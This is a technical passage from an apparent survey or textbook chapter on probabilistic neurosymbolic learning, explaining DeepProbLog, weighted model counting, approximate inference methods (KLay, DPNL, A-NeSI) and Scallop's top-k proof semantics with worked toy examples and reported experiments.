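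The one-bit version of visual Sudoku has the same problem on a larger scale. In a valid grid, each cell is equally likely to contain any of the nine digits, so the label "valid" gives no gradient to a network that assigns every digit the same probability. This happens even though the network gives the grid a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ of being valid. Real networks start with small random differences between their predictions, so their initial gradient is weak but not zero.

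A label that is useless at first can become informative later. Suppose the other labels have taught the network to read image A as a 4 with probability 0.9, while its prediction for image B is still uniform. A sum of 9 now gives image B a posterior of 0.9 for "5", so the gradient on the score for "5" is −0.8, while image A's gradient is still zero. The network's confident reading of image A acts as a label for image B even when that reading is wrong. If image A actually shows a 3, the same gradient teaches the network to read a 6 as a 5.

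Weak signals can also add up over many examples, because the true digit fits every correct label while wrong digits fit only some. Suppose a network gives every digit equal probability. For an image of a 0 paired with random digits, the average posterior is 0.293 for "0" and 0.193 for "1", the next highest. For an image of a 4, the average posterior still favours the true digit, but by much less, with 0.139 for "4" and 0.122 for "3". *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023) tested this kind of learning on weighted sums of two digits, with the weights unknown. Trained on 4,000 such examples and no labelled digits, two neurosymbolic systems classified single digits with average accuracies of 96% and 97%.

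How quickly a network learns each symbol depends on how informative the labels are and how often the informative ones occur. *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) analyses a task in which the label is the larger of two digits. A label of 0 identifies both digits but occurs for only 1 pair in 100. A label of 9 fits 19 pairs, so it occurs 19 times as often, and it still gives a uniform network a gradient of −0.43 on the score for "9". The analysis suggests that 0 is therefore harder to learn than 9, and that the order reverses if the training set contains every label equally often. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that the rules alone can create such imbalances, even when all digits are equally common in the images.

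### What the method assumes

The marginal likelihood works with any distribution over symbols, including the graphical models that Marra and colleagues mention, in which symbols can depend on one another. The usual assumption that symbols are independent affects training even in the toy example. The posterior allows only (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the network matched the posterior for each image separately, it would assign a total probability of about 0.48 to (1, 1) and (2, 2), which have the wrong sum. A network that predicts the symbols independently can reach zero loss here only by becoming certain of one of the two allowed pairs, which may be the wrong one.

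The method also treats the rules and labels as fixed and correct. If the recorded sum in the toy example were 4, only the pair (2, 2) would fit, and the gradient would push both images towards "2" as firmly as if each had a digit label. If the recorded sum were 5, no pair would fit, so the probability would be zero and its logarithm undefined.

The sum can have exponentially many terms, and computing it exactly is #P-hard in general. In four-digit addition, for example, 10,000 pairs of numbers add up to the label 9,999.

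## DeepProbLog and the cost of exact inference

Adding up the assignments that fit an answer takes a logical formula for every training example. DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) derives these formulas from a short program, which avoids writing thousands of them by hand. The language extends ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities.

### Possible worlds

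A ProbLog program consists of Prolog rules and probabilistic facts. A standard example is a burglar alarm that also goes off in earthquakes:

```
calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
0.5::hears_alarm(mary).
0.4::hears_alarm(john).
0.2::earthquake.
0.1::burglary.
```

Each fact with a number in front is true with that probability, independently of the others. A choice of true or false for every such fact defines a possible world, and the rules determine what else is true in it. Four facts give 16 worlds. In one of them, there is a burglary but no earthquake, and Mary hears the alarm but John does not. The rules imply that Mary calls, and the probability of this world is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024.

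The probability of a query q is the total probability of the worlds in which it holds:

P(q) = Σ (over worlds where q holds) Π (facts that are true) pᵢ · Π (facts that are false) (1 − pᵢ)

This is a weighted model count. Whether John hears the alarm doesn't affect whether Mary calls, so only three combinations of the other facts matter. The probability that Mary hears the alarm and there was only an earthquake is 0.09, that she hears it and there was only a burglary is 0.04, and that she hears it and there were both is 0.01. She therefore calls with probability 0.14, the sum of the three.

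Adding the probabilities of the proofs would give too high a number. One proof needs an earthquake and Mary hearing the alarm (0.10), and the other needs a burglary and Mary hearing the alarm (0.05). Their sum, 0.15, double-counts the worlds where both proofs hold. Exact inference has to avoid this error.

ProbLog represents choices with more than two outcomes as annotated disjunctions. For example, an annotated disjunction can assign probability 0.4 to no earthquake, 0.4 to a mild one and 0.2 to a severe one.

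### Neural predicates

DeepProbLog adds one construct to ProbLog, the neural predicate. It is an annotated disjunction whose probabilities come from a neural network. For MNIST addition, its declaration goes above the addition rule:

```
nn(digit_net, [Image], Digit, [0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(Image, Digit).
addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), Sum is M + N.
```

The first line declares that the network `digit_net` takes an image and returns a probability for each of the ten digits. The network can have any architecture as long as its output probabilities sum to one. After it runs, its outputs replace the `nn` term, leaving an ordinary ProbLog program, so the probabilities DeepProbLog computes have the same meaning as ProbLog's.

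### One training step

In the example with digits 0 to 2, the network has read images A and B, and the label is the sum 3. The training step starts from the query `addition(a, b, 3)`.

**Grounding.** ProbLog searches backwards from the query and replaces the variables in the rules with the specific images and digits that could prove it. Only two versions of the addition rule remain, one with A = 1 and B = 2 and one with A = 2 and B = 1. Grounding leaves out the possibility that an image is a "0" because no proof uses it.

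The surviving rules become a propositional formula that is true exactly when the query holds: "(A is 1 and B is 2) or (A is 2 and B is 1)".

Knowledge compilation rewrites a formula into a form that makes counting easy. DeepProbLog uses sentential decision diagrams, in which parts joined by "and" share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied, and parts joined by "or" can never be true together, so their probabilities can be added. Replacing every "and" with a multiplication and every "or" with an addition produces an arithmetic circuit. The toy formula needs little rewriting, since image A cannot be both a 1 and a 2. The alarm formula, "Mary hears and (burglary or earthquake)", must become "Mary hears and (burglary or (no burglary and earthquake))". Its circuit then computes 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14.

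**Evaluating.** The circuit can compute the gradient along with the probability if it works on pairs instead of single numbers. A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that obey familiar rules of arithmetic, and any semiring can run on the circuit. In the gradient semiring, each value is a pair (p, g), where p is a probability and g is the vector of its derivatives:

(p, g) ⊕ (q, h) = (p + q, g + h)

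(p, g) ⊗ (q, h) = (p·q, q·g + p·h)

These are the sum rule and the product rule of calculus. Each network output enters the circuit with its probability and a vector that has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. A fact with a fixed probability enters with a vector of zeros, and the negation of a fact (p, g) enters as (1 − p, −g). The toy example gives:

| Node of the circuit | Probability | Derivatives for "A is 1", "A is 2", "B is 1", "B is 2" |
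|---|---|---|
| A is 1 | 0.6 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B is 2 | 0.35 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| A is 1 and B is 2 | 0.21 | 0.35, 0, 0, 0.6 |
| A is 2 and B is 1 | 0.135 | 0, 0.45, 0.3, 0 |
| The sum is 3 | 0.345 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.3, 0.6 |

**Passing the gradient to the network.** For a network parameter θ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂P) · Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ) · (∂pᵢ/∂θ)

With L = −log P, the first factor is −1/0.345, or −2.90. Multiplying it by the last row of the table gives the gradient on the network's outputs, for example −1.74 for "B is 2". Ordinary backpropagation continues from there. At the input to the softmax layer, the gradient on the score for "2" in image B is −0.259, which matches the prediction minus the posterior. Training the network requires only these derivatives from the logic program, which never uses the network's parameters.

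The same pass can fit probabilities in the program itself. In the alarm example, the probability that Mary calls has derivative 0.45 with respect to the earthquake's probability and 0.4 with respect to the burglary's, so training on examples of calls could fit both.

### What a program can express

ProbLog inherits Prolog's recursion and structured terms, so DeepProbLog is Turing equivalent and can in principle express any computation. For numbers with several digits, the programmer adds a recursive rule that goes through a list of images, multiplying the running total by ten and adding the next digit. The same program and digit network then work for lists of any length.

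Conclusions derived from independent basic facts can depend on each other if they share a cause. John calls with probability 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112, where 0.28 is the probability that the alarm rings. If Mary has called, the alarm must have rung, and the probability that John calls rises to 0.4. Marra and colleagues use this point against the claim that neurosymbolic systems require independent concepts. The addition program uses separate network predictions for each digit, but the language does not require this.

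Probabilistic rules can also describe flaws in the data. The marginal likelihood treats every label as correct, but a programmer can add a probabilistic fact under which the recorded sum is, with some unknown probability, a random number from 0 to 18. Manhaeve and colleagues tested such a program on MNIST addition with corrupted training labels. When 80% of the labels were random, the program with the extra fact estimated their share at 0.803 and reached 73.2% accuracy on clean test data, compared with 46.4% for the ordinary DeepProbLog program and 8.8% for a purely neural baseline.

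### The experiments of 2018 to 2021

The main comparison was with a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. It had to learn the sum directly from the images:

| Task | Training examples | DeepProbLog | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
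| One-digit numbers | 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 95.2% | 60.9% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 87.2% | 1.3% |
| Two-digit numbers | 150 | 72.7% | 0.8% |

A two-digit example contains four images, twice as many as a one-digit example, so 15,000 two-digit examples contain as many digits as 30,000 one-digit examples. DeepProbLog's accuracy falls only slightly with the longer numbers because its network still has to learn just ten digits. The convolutional baseline has to learn addition from the examples as well, and it must classify each example into one of 199 possible sums. With 1,500 training examples, it gets fewer than eight per sum on average.

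Manhaeve and colleagues also gave DeepProbLog incomplete programs and trained networks to fill the gaps. They compared it with differentiable Forth, an interpreter for the Forth programming language that lets gradients flow through a program's execution. One program was a bubble sort that left open whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. The sorting experiments used 256 training examples. Both systems learned to sort perfectly from lists of two or three numbers. With training lists of four, differentiable Forth's accuracy fell to 49.2% on test lists of eight numbers and 20.7% on lists of 64, while DeepProbLog stayed at 100% with training lists of up to six. On arithmetic word problems, with 300 training examples, both systems reached 96 to 97%.

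A third group of experiments combined networks with unknown probabilities in the program. In one game, a player tosses a possibly biased coin and draws a ball from each of two urns. DeepProbLog learned from 256 games and their outcomes to recognise the coin's sides and the balls' colours, and it also learned the coin's bias and the mixture in each urn. It then correctly predicted the outcomes of all 64 test games.

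These tasks are small, but exact inference already slows training in the sorting experiment as the lists get longer. Reaching perfect accuracy took 11 seconds with training lists of two numbers, 32 seconds with four and 245 seconds with six.

### Where the time goes

For one-digit addition, Manhaeve and colleagues measured about 0.01 seconds per example for grounding and compiling, and 0.002 seconds for running the network and the circuit. For a simplified poker game, their largest program, these steps took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds.

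A circuit's structure depends on the query and not on the network's current probabilities, so DeepProbLog can compile it once and store it. In single-digit addition, all pairs of images with the sum 8 share one circuit, and the 30,000 training examples need only 19 circuits. Reuse saves less work as the number of possible answers grows. Four-digit addition has 19,999 possible sums, but the 60,000 MNIST training images are enough for only 7,500 examples, so most circuits would apply to very few examples.

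The circuits also grow, because each added digit gives a sum about ten times as many proofs. There are six ways to get 13 by adding two one-digit numbers, and 64 ways to get 135 by adding two two-digit numbers. A circuit that covers every possible sum has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but compiling a formula into one is #P-hard, and in the worst case the circuit's size grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

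The formula can become unmanageably large even before compilation. Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference*, analyse programs without structured terms or negation. Once every fact is known to be true or false, checking a query in these programs takes polynomial time, but the formula listing all its proofs can be factorial in the square root of the program's size. In a road network, for example, it is easy to check whether one town is reachable from another, but there can be an enormous number of routes between them.

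Exact inference can nevertheless be fast even when many assignments fit the label. In multi-digit addition, the columns already processed affect the remaining ones only through the carry. Working from right to left, one can store the probability that the digits so far match the label and produce a carry of 0, and the same for a carry of 1. In each new column, the label, the first digit and the incoming carry determine the second digit, so only 20 combinations fit. A 15-digit sum therefore needs about 300 small products, although 10¹⁵ pairs of numbers may fit the label. Sudoku has no such chain of columns, since every cell interacts with cells in its row, column and box.

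### Approximate gradients are hard to compute too

Gradient descent tolerates some error, so training might not need exact inference. Computing the exact derivative of a weighted model count is #P-complete, like computing the count itself. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, Maene and colleagues proved that approximating the derivative is still NP-hard when the relative error may exceed a chosen bound ε with probability at most δ.

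The guarantee concerns relative error because the gradient is often close to zero early in training. An estimator that always returned zero would then have a tiny squared error, but the network would learn nothing from it.

The simplest estimator samples symbols from the network's probabilities and checks how often they give the right answer. The number of samples required is proportional to 1/P, where P is the probability of the right answer. With an untrained network and a four-digit sum, estimating P to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes millions of samples for a single training example.

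Sampling becomes easier as the network grows confident, because one set of symbols then accounts for most of the probability. Maene and colleagues trained a network on four-digit addition with exact inference and compared the sampled gradient with the exact one during training. The two began to agree after about 700 steps. A system that relied on sampling from the start would have to get that far without a useful gradient. Labels for a few symbols would not remove the problem, because in the worst case the network must already be right about nearly all the variables. The share it can get wrong shrinks in inverse proportion to their number.

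Their own estimator, WeightME, draws assignments that satisfy the formula, in proportion to their probability. In the toy example it would draw (1, 2) about 61% of the time and (2, 1) about 39%. For a variable x with weight w(x), it averages 1/w(x) over the draws in which x is true and −1/(1 − w(x)) over those in which it is false. This average approaches the derivative of the logarithm of the count. The number of draws does not grow with the formula as long as the answer shifts the variable's probability by some minimum amount. The hard part is producing the draws, which requires a SAT solver. The number of solver calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but a single call can take exponential time.

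Maene and colleagues compared estimators by their cosine similarity to the exact gradient, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On formulas from model counting competitions, WeightME with 100 draws had yearly averages between 0.72 and 0.82. Plain sampling with 10,000 draws never averaged above 0.04. The best polynomial-time approximation, based on fuzzy logic, had yearly averages between 0.54 and 0.64. On a simpler set of rules for self-driving cars, fuzzy logic scored 0.92, close to WeightME's 0.96.

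Maene and colleagues then used the polynomial-time approximations to raise the probability of 33 easier formulas, and none of the approximations succeeded consistently. Exact solvers could handle all 33, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had selected formulas that exact solvers could solve. Competition formulas may also be unlike the rules in a typical perception task.

### Running the circuits on a GPU

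Training compiles a circuit once and evaluates it thousands of times, so evaluation speed matters a lot. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast at applying one operation to many numbers at once, but arithmetic circuits have irregular connections, and earlier systems processed them one node at a time. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reorganises a circuit into layers so that each layer depends only on the one before it. Where a connection would skip a layer, it inserts a node that passes the value along unchanged. Computing each layer then takes only two standard operations, looking up values from the previous layer and adding or multiplying them in groups.

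KLay also merges identical parts of different circuits. The 19 circuits for one-digit addition become one circuit with 19 outputs, so the GPU can process many training examples together.

KLay's gains are largest for big circuits. The circuit for finding the lowest-weight path across a 12×12 map from the game Warcraft has over a million nodes. Computing the probability and gradient node by node for a batch of 128 examples took 11.5 seconds on a CPU and 18.9 seconds on a GPU. KLay took 1.6 milliseconds on the GPU, less than the 2.8 milliseconds the neural network took. On one-digit addition, a pass through the training data took DeepProbLog 242 seconds and KLay 1.3 seconds.

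KLay's results remain exact because it performs the same additions and multiplications in a different arrangement. It does not reduce the size of the circuit or the time needed to compile it. The Warcraft circuit has 1.16 million nodes in KLay's form and 1.11 million in the original, and a formula too large to compile still cannot be evaluated on the GPU.

### Searching instead of compiling

Valentin and colleagues' 2025 paper introduced DPNL, an algorithm that avoids both the formula and the circuit. It assigns values to the symbols one at a time and calls a procedure, the oracle, after each assignment. The oracle returns 1 if every way of completing the assignment gives the right answer and 0 if none does. Otherwise it returns "unknown", and DPNL tries each value of another symbol.

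In the toy example, suppose the oracle uses the fact that no digit exceeds 2. DPNL starts with image A. If A is 0, the sum cannot reach 3, so the oracle returns 0 and DPNL skips image B. If A is 1, the oracle returns "unknown", and only B = 2 works. If A is 2, only B = 1 works. The result is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.345, the exact probability.

The result is exact as long as the oracle never returns a wrong 0 or 1 and always returns one of them once every symbol has a value. An oracle that returns "unknown" too often only slows the search. A programmer can therefore start with a simple oracle that runs the ordinary program on the symbols assigned so far and returns "unknown" if the program needs a symbol that has no value yet. A logical solver or a purpose-built procedure can replace it later.

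For addition, the simple oracle works through the columns from right to left and rejects a pair of digits as soon as it produces the wrong digit in the sum. Ten of the 100 pairs survive in each column, so the search grows about tenfold with each extra digit instead of a hundredfold. The measured times fit this estimate, at 0.0011 seconds per example for one digit, 0.0099 for two, 0.108 for three and 1.25 for four. DeepProbLog took 0.48 seconds for two digits and did not finish training on three within the six-hour limit. DPNL makes exact inference feasible for a couple more digits, but its running time still grows exponentially, while that of tracking carries grows linearly.

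A revised version of *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) adds a task with little data, recognising 11 plant species from 330 training photographs of leaves. The network predicts the leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a fixed decision tree names the species. DPNL reached 80.8% accuracy, against 43.3% for DeepProbLog. Both systems compute exact probabilities, which should be identical for the same network and rules, so the gap must come from a difference in setup or training and is not evidence for a better inference method.

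### Stopping early with certified bounds

ApproxDPNL runs the same search but can stop early. It keeps a lower bound, the total probability of the assignments that certainly give the right answer, and an upper bound, which adds the probability of the assignments still undecided. In the toy example the bounds start at 0 and 1. Rejecting A = 0 lowers the upper bound to 0.9. Once the search has tried every value of B with A = 1, the bounds are 0.21 and 0.51. The difference of 0.30 is the probability that A = 2, which the search has not yet examined.

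The user can stop once the bounds are at most 2ε apart, because their midpoint is then within ε of the exact probability. Stopping at bounds of 0.21 and 0.51 would give an estimate of 0.36 with an error of at most 0.15, and the true error would be 0.015. The user can instead limit the relative error or the running time, and the bounds hold in every case.

The bounds apply to the probability of the answer, not its gradient, and two functions can have similar values but different slopes. The evidence that the gradient is good enough for training is therefore experimental. With a time limit on each example, ApproxDPNL reached 82.7% accuracy on four-digit addition, against 83.2% for the exact search, and took 0.27 seconds per example instead of 6.1. Training also tolerated loose estimates, with accuracy holding up until the permitted relative error was about 0.6 for two-digit numbers and about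 0.4 for four-digit numbers.

Training failed when the time limit was too short. On the task of classifying 4×4 Sudoku grids as valid or invalid, a limit of 0.06 seconds per example left accuracy near 50%, which is chance, while 0.08 seconds gave 88%. Longer limits barely improved accuracy. With eight-digit numbers, ApproxDPNL averaged 72.3%, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. On 9×9 Sudoku grids, the exact search timed out, while ApproxDPNL reached 75.7% starting from a pretrained digit reader.

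### Learning to predict the count

A neural network can also replace the counting. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam et al., 2022) trains a prediction network that takes the perception network's table of probabilities and outputs a probability for each possible answer. In the toy example, it would take the six probabilities for images A and B and learn to give the sum 3 a probability near 0.345.

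The training data for the prediction network take almost no compute to generate and need no images. A-NeSI draws a random table of probabilities, draws symbols from that table, and runs the solver, which can be any program, once on those symbols to get an answer. The prediction network learns to predict the answer from the table. After many examples, its outputs approximate the probabilities that exact inference would compute. To train the perception network, A-NeSI minimises −log q(y | P), where P is the table for the real images and q is the prediction network's estimate, and backpropagates through the prediction network.

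The random tables have to resemble those the perception network will produce, so A-NeSI fits a probability distribution to recent tables. It keeps this distribution spread out, because otherwise the prediction network learns to ignore its input. The answer must also be divisible into small parts. With 15-digit numbers there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible sums, too many for one output each, so the network predicts the sum digit by digit.

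The cost per example then grows almost linearly with the number of digits. van Krieken and colleagues trained on sums of 15-digit numbers, where earlier systems had stopped at four digits. They also report moving from 4×4 to 9×9 grids in Sudoku classification and from 12×12 to 30×30 maps in path finding. They describe the obstacle for exact inference as having to enumerate about 10¹⁵ options, but tracking carries avoids this enumeration. Sudoku is the harder test. A-NeSI classified 9×9 grids with 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Valentin and colleagues raised this to 72% by starting from a trained digit reader.

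In Valentin and colleagues' comparison on four-digit addition, A-NeSI reached at most 66% accuracy, against 83% for exact DPNL. They trained all the systems briefly with similar settings, and note that A-NeSI's own developers reported 92.6% after 100 passes through the data. The comparison therefore shows that A-NeSI learns more slowly per pass, not that it ends up less accurate. A-NeSI is also much faster per example, taking 0.014 seconds with eight-digit numbers against 1.94 for ApproxDPNL.

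A-NeSI gives no bound on the error of its probabilities. Its gradient has no sampling noise beyond the choice of training examples, but it is biased wherever the prediction network is wrong. An optional second network proposes the symbols behind an answer, and a symbolic pruner can remove impossible choices. For a sum of 13, the pruner rules out 0 to 3 as the first digit, because the second digit is at most 9. Pruning guarantees that the proposed symbols fit the rules, but not that they are correct or that their probability is accurate. At test time, a user can skip the prediction network by running the real solver on the most probable symbols.

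*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* lists A-NeSI's need for a distribution over probability tables as a significant limitation. It also notes that the experiments cover only particular neurosymbolic tasks, so A-NeSI's accuracy on general weighted model counting problems is unknown.

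## Scallop and reasoning with the most probable proofs

DeepProbLog collects every proof of an answer before it computes a probability, and the number of proofs often makes it slow. Scallop, the Datalog-based language that Li and colleagues published in 2023, can keep only the k most probable proofs after each reasoning step, where the user picks k. A small k reduces computation, but the resulting probability is usually lower than the exact one, and its gradient can point in a different direction.

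### A language of tables and rules

A Scallop program receives the perception network's outputs as rows in tables, each with a probability, and its rules derive new rows. MNIST addition needs one rule besides the declarations of the two input tables:

`rel sum_2(a + b) = digit_1(a), digit_2(b)`

Unlike Prolog, Datalog works forwards from the facts, so one run of this program derives all 19 possible sums. In their experiments, Li and colleagues use a loss that treats each possible sum as a separate yes/no question, so training raises the probability of the right sum and lowers the probabilities of the wrong ones. They chose Datalog partly because it can use query optimisations from database research.

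Their program for the maze game uses negation, recursion and aggregation, the language's three main features. It uses negation to define a safe cell as one that does not contain an enemy, and recursion to extend a path one step at a time from one safe cell to the next. It uses aggregation to count the flags, because finding more than one means that the network has misread the picture. A 2021 version of Scallop had neither negation nor aggregation and could not express five of the eight applications on which Li and colleagues tested the 2023 version.

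Negation and aggregation must be stratified, which means a table may not depend on its own negation or on a count of its own rows. The compiler rejects a rule such as "something is true if nothing is true" because no consistent answer exists.

Scallop's main limitation compared with Prolog is its weaker support for structured data. The 2023 version stores numbers, truth values, characters and strings, but not lists or trees. A DeepProbLog program can read a long number by working through a list of images, while a Scallop programmer has to store each digit in a table with its position. *Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop*, a later tutorial by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), includes user-defined structured types, which narrow this gap. Unlike classical Datalog programs, Scallop programs are not guaranteed to terminate, because their rules can create new values through arithmetic.

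Arithmetic can fail on a misread symbol, for example when the network reads a denominator as 0. Scallop then drops that one derived row and continues with the other readings.

### Tags and how rules combine them

In ordinary Datalog, a fact is either in a table or absent. Scallop attaches a tag to every fact and combines the tags as the rules run. This builds on the provenance semiring, which database researchers introduced in 2007 as a general way to record how a query derived each row. A provenance semiring consists of a set of tags, a "multiply" for facts that a rule needs together, and an "add" for alternative ways of deriving the same fact. Li and colleagues added a "not" and a test for when a recursion can stop.

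A run starts by giving each input fact a tag based on the network's probability. When a rule joins two facts, Scallop multiplies their tags. When two derivations produce the same fact, it adds their tags. At the end, it converts the tag of each answer into a probability and a gradient. Changing the tags changes the kind of reasoning but not the program. Li and colleagues describe three sets of tags that support training:

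| Operation | Max-min | Add-mult | Top-k proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input fact | its probability | its probability | one proof that contains the fact |
| Add ("or") | the larger tag | the sum, at most 1 | pool the proofs, keep the best k |
| Multiply ("and") | the smaller tag | the product | merge the proofs in pairs, drop contradictions, keep the best k |
| Not | 1 minus the tag | 1 minus the tag | negate the proofs, rewrite them as new proofs, drop contradictions, keep the best k |
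| Final step | none | none | weighted model count of the remaining proofs |

Max-min and add-mult tags also contain a vector of derivatives, like the pairs in DeepProbLog's gradient semiring. The structures give different numbers for the two running examples, the toy addition with digits 0 to 2 and the burglar alarm:

| Tags | "The sum is 3" | "Mary calls" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.345 | 0.14 |
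| Max-min | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Add-mult | 0.345 | 0.15 |
| Top-1 proofs | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Top-2 proofs | 0.345 | 0.14 |

Max-min, a form of fuzzy logic, scores a proof by its least probable fact and an answer by its highest-scoring proof. It takes little compute because every operation runs in constant time, but only one input fact receives a gradient. In the toy example this fact is "B is 2", so the prediction for image A gets no gradient from the label. Add-mult is exact when at most one proof can hold at a time, as in addition, but it double-counts in the alarm example.

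### Recursion

With recursive rules, a fact can have many proofs, some of them very long. *A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation* (2021) gives two ways to define a fact's tag. One adds up the tags of all its proofs, and the other solves a system of equations with one unknown for each fact that the program could derive. Scallop uses the second definition and applies the rules repeatedly until the tags stop changing.

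Suppose a network assigns probability 0.5 to a direct step from a to c, 0.9 to a step from a to b, and 0.8 to a step from b to c. With top-1 proofs, the first round tags "there is a path from a to c" with the direct step. In the second round, the detour through b replaces it because its probability, 0.72, is higher. The third round changes nothing, so the recursion stops at 0.72, whereas the exact probability that at least one route exists is 0.86.

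Ordinary Datalog would have stopped earlier because it already had the fact after the first round. In one of Li and colleagues' small mazes, it stops after four rounds, while Scallop with max-min tags takes seven. In the extra rounds, Scallop finds a longer path that avoids the enemies, which raises the tag from 0.1 to 0.9.

This procedure can only end if following a loop leaves a tag unchanged. Max-min tags meet this condition because a longer route through the same cells cannot have a higher minimum probability. Add-mult tags would keep growing, so Scallop stops their recursion as soon as no new facts appear, even if better proofs of the known facts remain. Li and colleagues therefore consider add-mult less suitable for complex recursive programs.

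### The top-k rule

A top-k tag is a list of at most k proofs. Each proof is a set of input facts that must be true or false, and its probability is

Pr(proof) = Π (facts that must be true) rᵢ · Π (facts that must be false) (1 − rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the probability of fact i. To add two tags, Scallop pools their proofs and keeps the k most probable. To multiply them, it merges every proof in one list with every proof in the other, which gives up to k² candidates, and again keeps the best k.

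Some of the merged proofs contradict themselves, for example by requiring that a cell both contains an enemy and does not, and Scallop removes them. This check alone would miss a proof in which one image is both a 1 and a 2, because these are two separate facts. An extended version therefore gives all the readings of an image the same identifier and also removes any proof that contains two facts with the same identifier.

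Negation takes more work and, in the worst case, time exponential in the number of facts. If an event has the proofs "x and y" and "z", then its negation is "(not x or not y) and not z". Scallop multiplies this out into the proofs "not x and not z" and "not y and not z", drops any contradictory proofs and keeps the k most probable.

After the rules have run, weighted model counting computes each answer's probability and gradient from its remaining proofs. It avoids double-counting among these proofs, so top-2 gives the correct 0.14 for Mary's call.

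### The toy example with one proof

The join produces nine pairs of digits, each with a single proof. Two of these pairs sum to 3, (1, 2) with probability 0.21 and (2, 1) with probability 0.135. With k = 1, Scallop keeps only (1, 2), so the probability of the right answer comes out as 0.21 instead of 0.345. The results for the five possible sums add up to 0.725 instead of 1, because every sum with more than one proof loses part of its probability.

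The gradient changes even more. As in exact training, the gradient on a score is the prediction minus the posterior, but the posterior now comes from a single proof. It is 1 for "A is 1" and "B is 2" and 0 for everything else. With the loss −log p, this gives:

| Image | Symbol | Exact gradient | Gradient with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "0" | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| A | "1" | −0.009 | −0.400 |
| A | "2" | −0.091 | +0.300 |
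| B | "0" | +0.200 | +0.200 |
| B | "1" | +0.059 | +0.450 |
| B | "2" | −0.259 | −0.650 |

The exact gradient raises image A's score for "2", while the top-1 gradient lowers it. The top-1 gradient equals the gradient from labeling the two images "1" and "2".

If the images show a 1 and a 2, this helps. A step of size 1 on the scores raises the exact probability of the right answer to 0.490, compared with 0.388 for a step along the exact gradient. But given the sum, the network assigns (2, 1) a probability of 39%. If the images show a 2 and a 1, the step pushes both predictions the wrong way, and (1, 2) goes from 1.6 times as probable as (2, 1) to 9.4 times. Scallop will then keep the wrong proof the next time it processes these images. Only other training examples can reverse the order, by changing how the network reads similar images.

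Exact training must also settle on one pair eventually, but it does so gradually, so other examples have more time to influence which one.

Setting k = 2 keeps both proofs and gives the exact result, provided that the final count treats the readings of an image as mutually exclusive. Treating them as independent facts would give 0.317, because the count would subtract the probability that both proofs hold at once.

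### Bounds, bias and lost proofs

For rules without negation, a top-k result never exceeds the exact probability, because the answer holds in every world where a kept proof holds. Raising the top-k result close to 1 therefore also brings the exact probability close to 1. The gap is widest when the network's predictions are least certain. Suppose an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1 and the label says that four digits add up to 18. There are 670 ways to do this, with a total probability of 0.067. Top-3 keeps three of them, with a total probability of 0.0003, and which three it keeps depends on tiny accidental differences in the network's outputs.

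The guarantee does not hold with negation. In the alarm example, the alarm rings after a burglary (0.1) or an earthquake (0.2), so it stays silent with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With k = 1, Scallop keeps only the earthquake as a proof of the alarm. Negating that proof gives a probability of 0.8 that the alarm stays silent, which is too high.

Because Scallop discards proofs after each operation, it can discard one that a later operation requires. Suppose the toy program has an extra rule that the first digit must be a 1 or a 2, and the label is 4. With k = 1, the tag for the extra rule keeps only "A is 1", the more probable reading. The sum 4 requires "A is 2", which contradicts "A is 1", so Scallop removes the merged proof. It then returns zero instead of the exact probability, 0.105, and the network gets no useful gradient from the example. With k = 2, the program recovers the exact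 value.

Increasing k reduces all these errors. With n input facts, setting k to 2ⁿ or more makes the reasoning exact, but then it takes as much computation as exact inference. Li and colleagues found that k = 3 was usually a good compromise between running time and accuracy.

### The eight applications of 2023

Li and colleagues tested Scallop on eight applications, for which the rules took between 2 and 51 lines:

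| Application | Task | Lines of rules | Best tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit puzzles | add, compare or count handwritten digits | 2 each | varied |
| Handwritten formulas | parse and evaluate a formula | 39 | top-5 |
| Pathfinder | decide whether dashes connect two dots | 4 | top-3 |
| Maze game | plan a path to the flag | 31 | top-1 |
| CLUTRR | work out family relations from a story | 8 | top-3 |
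| Mugen | match short game videos to descriptions | 46 | add-mult |
| CLEVR | answer questions about images of simple objects | 51 | max-min |
| VQAR | answer queries about photographs using common-sense facts | 42 | top-10 |

In the maze game, the 99.4% success rate came from using top-1 proofs as tags. The success rate on test games was only 8.8% with max-min tags and 7.8% with add-mult tags. The program gives every cell a probability of 0.99 so that longer paths score lower, but under max-min this penalty does not grow with path length, which probably explains part of max-min's low success rate.

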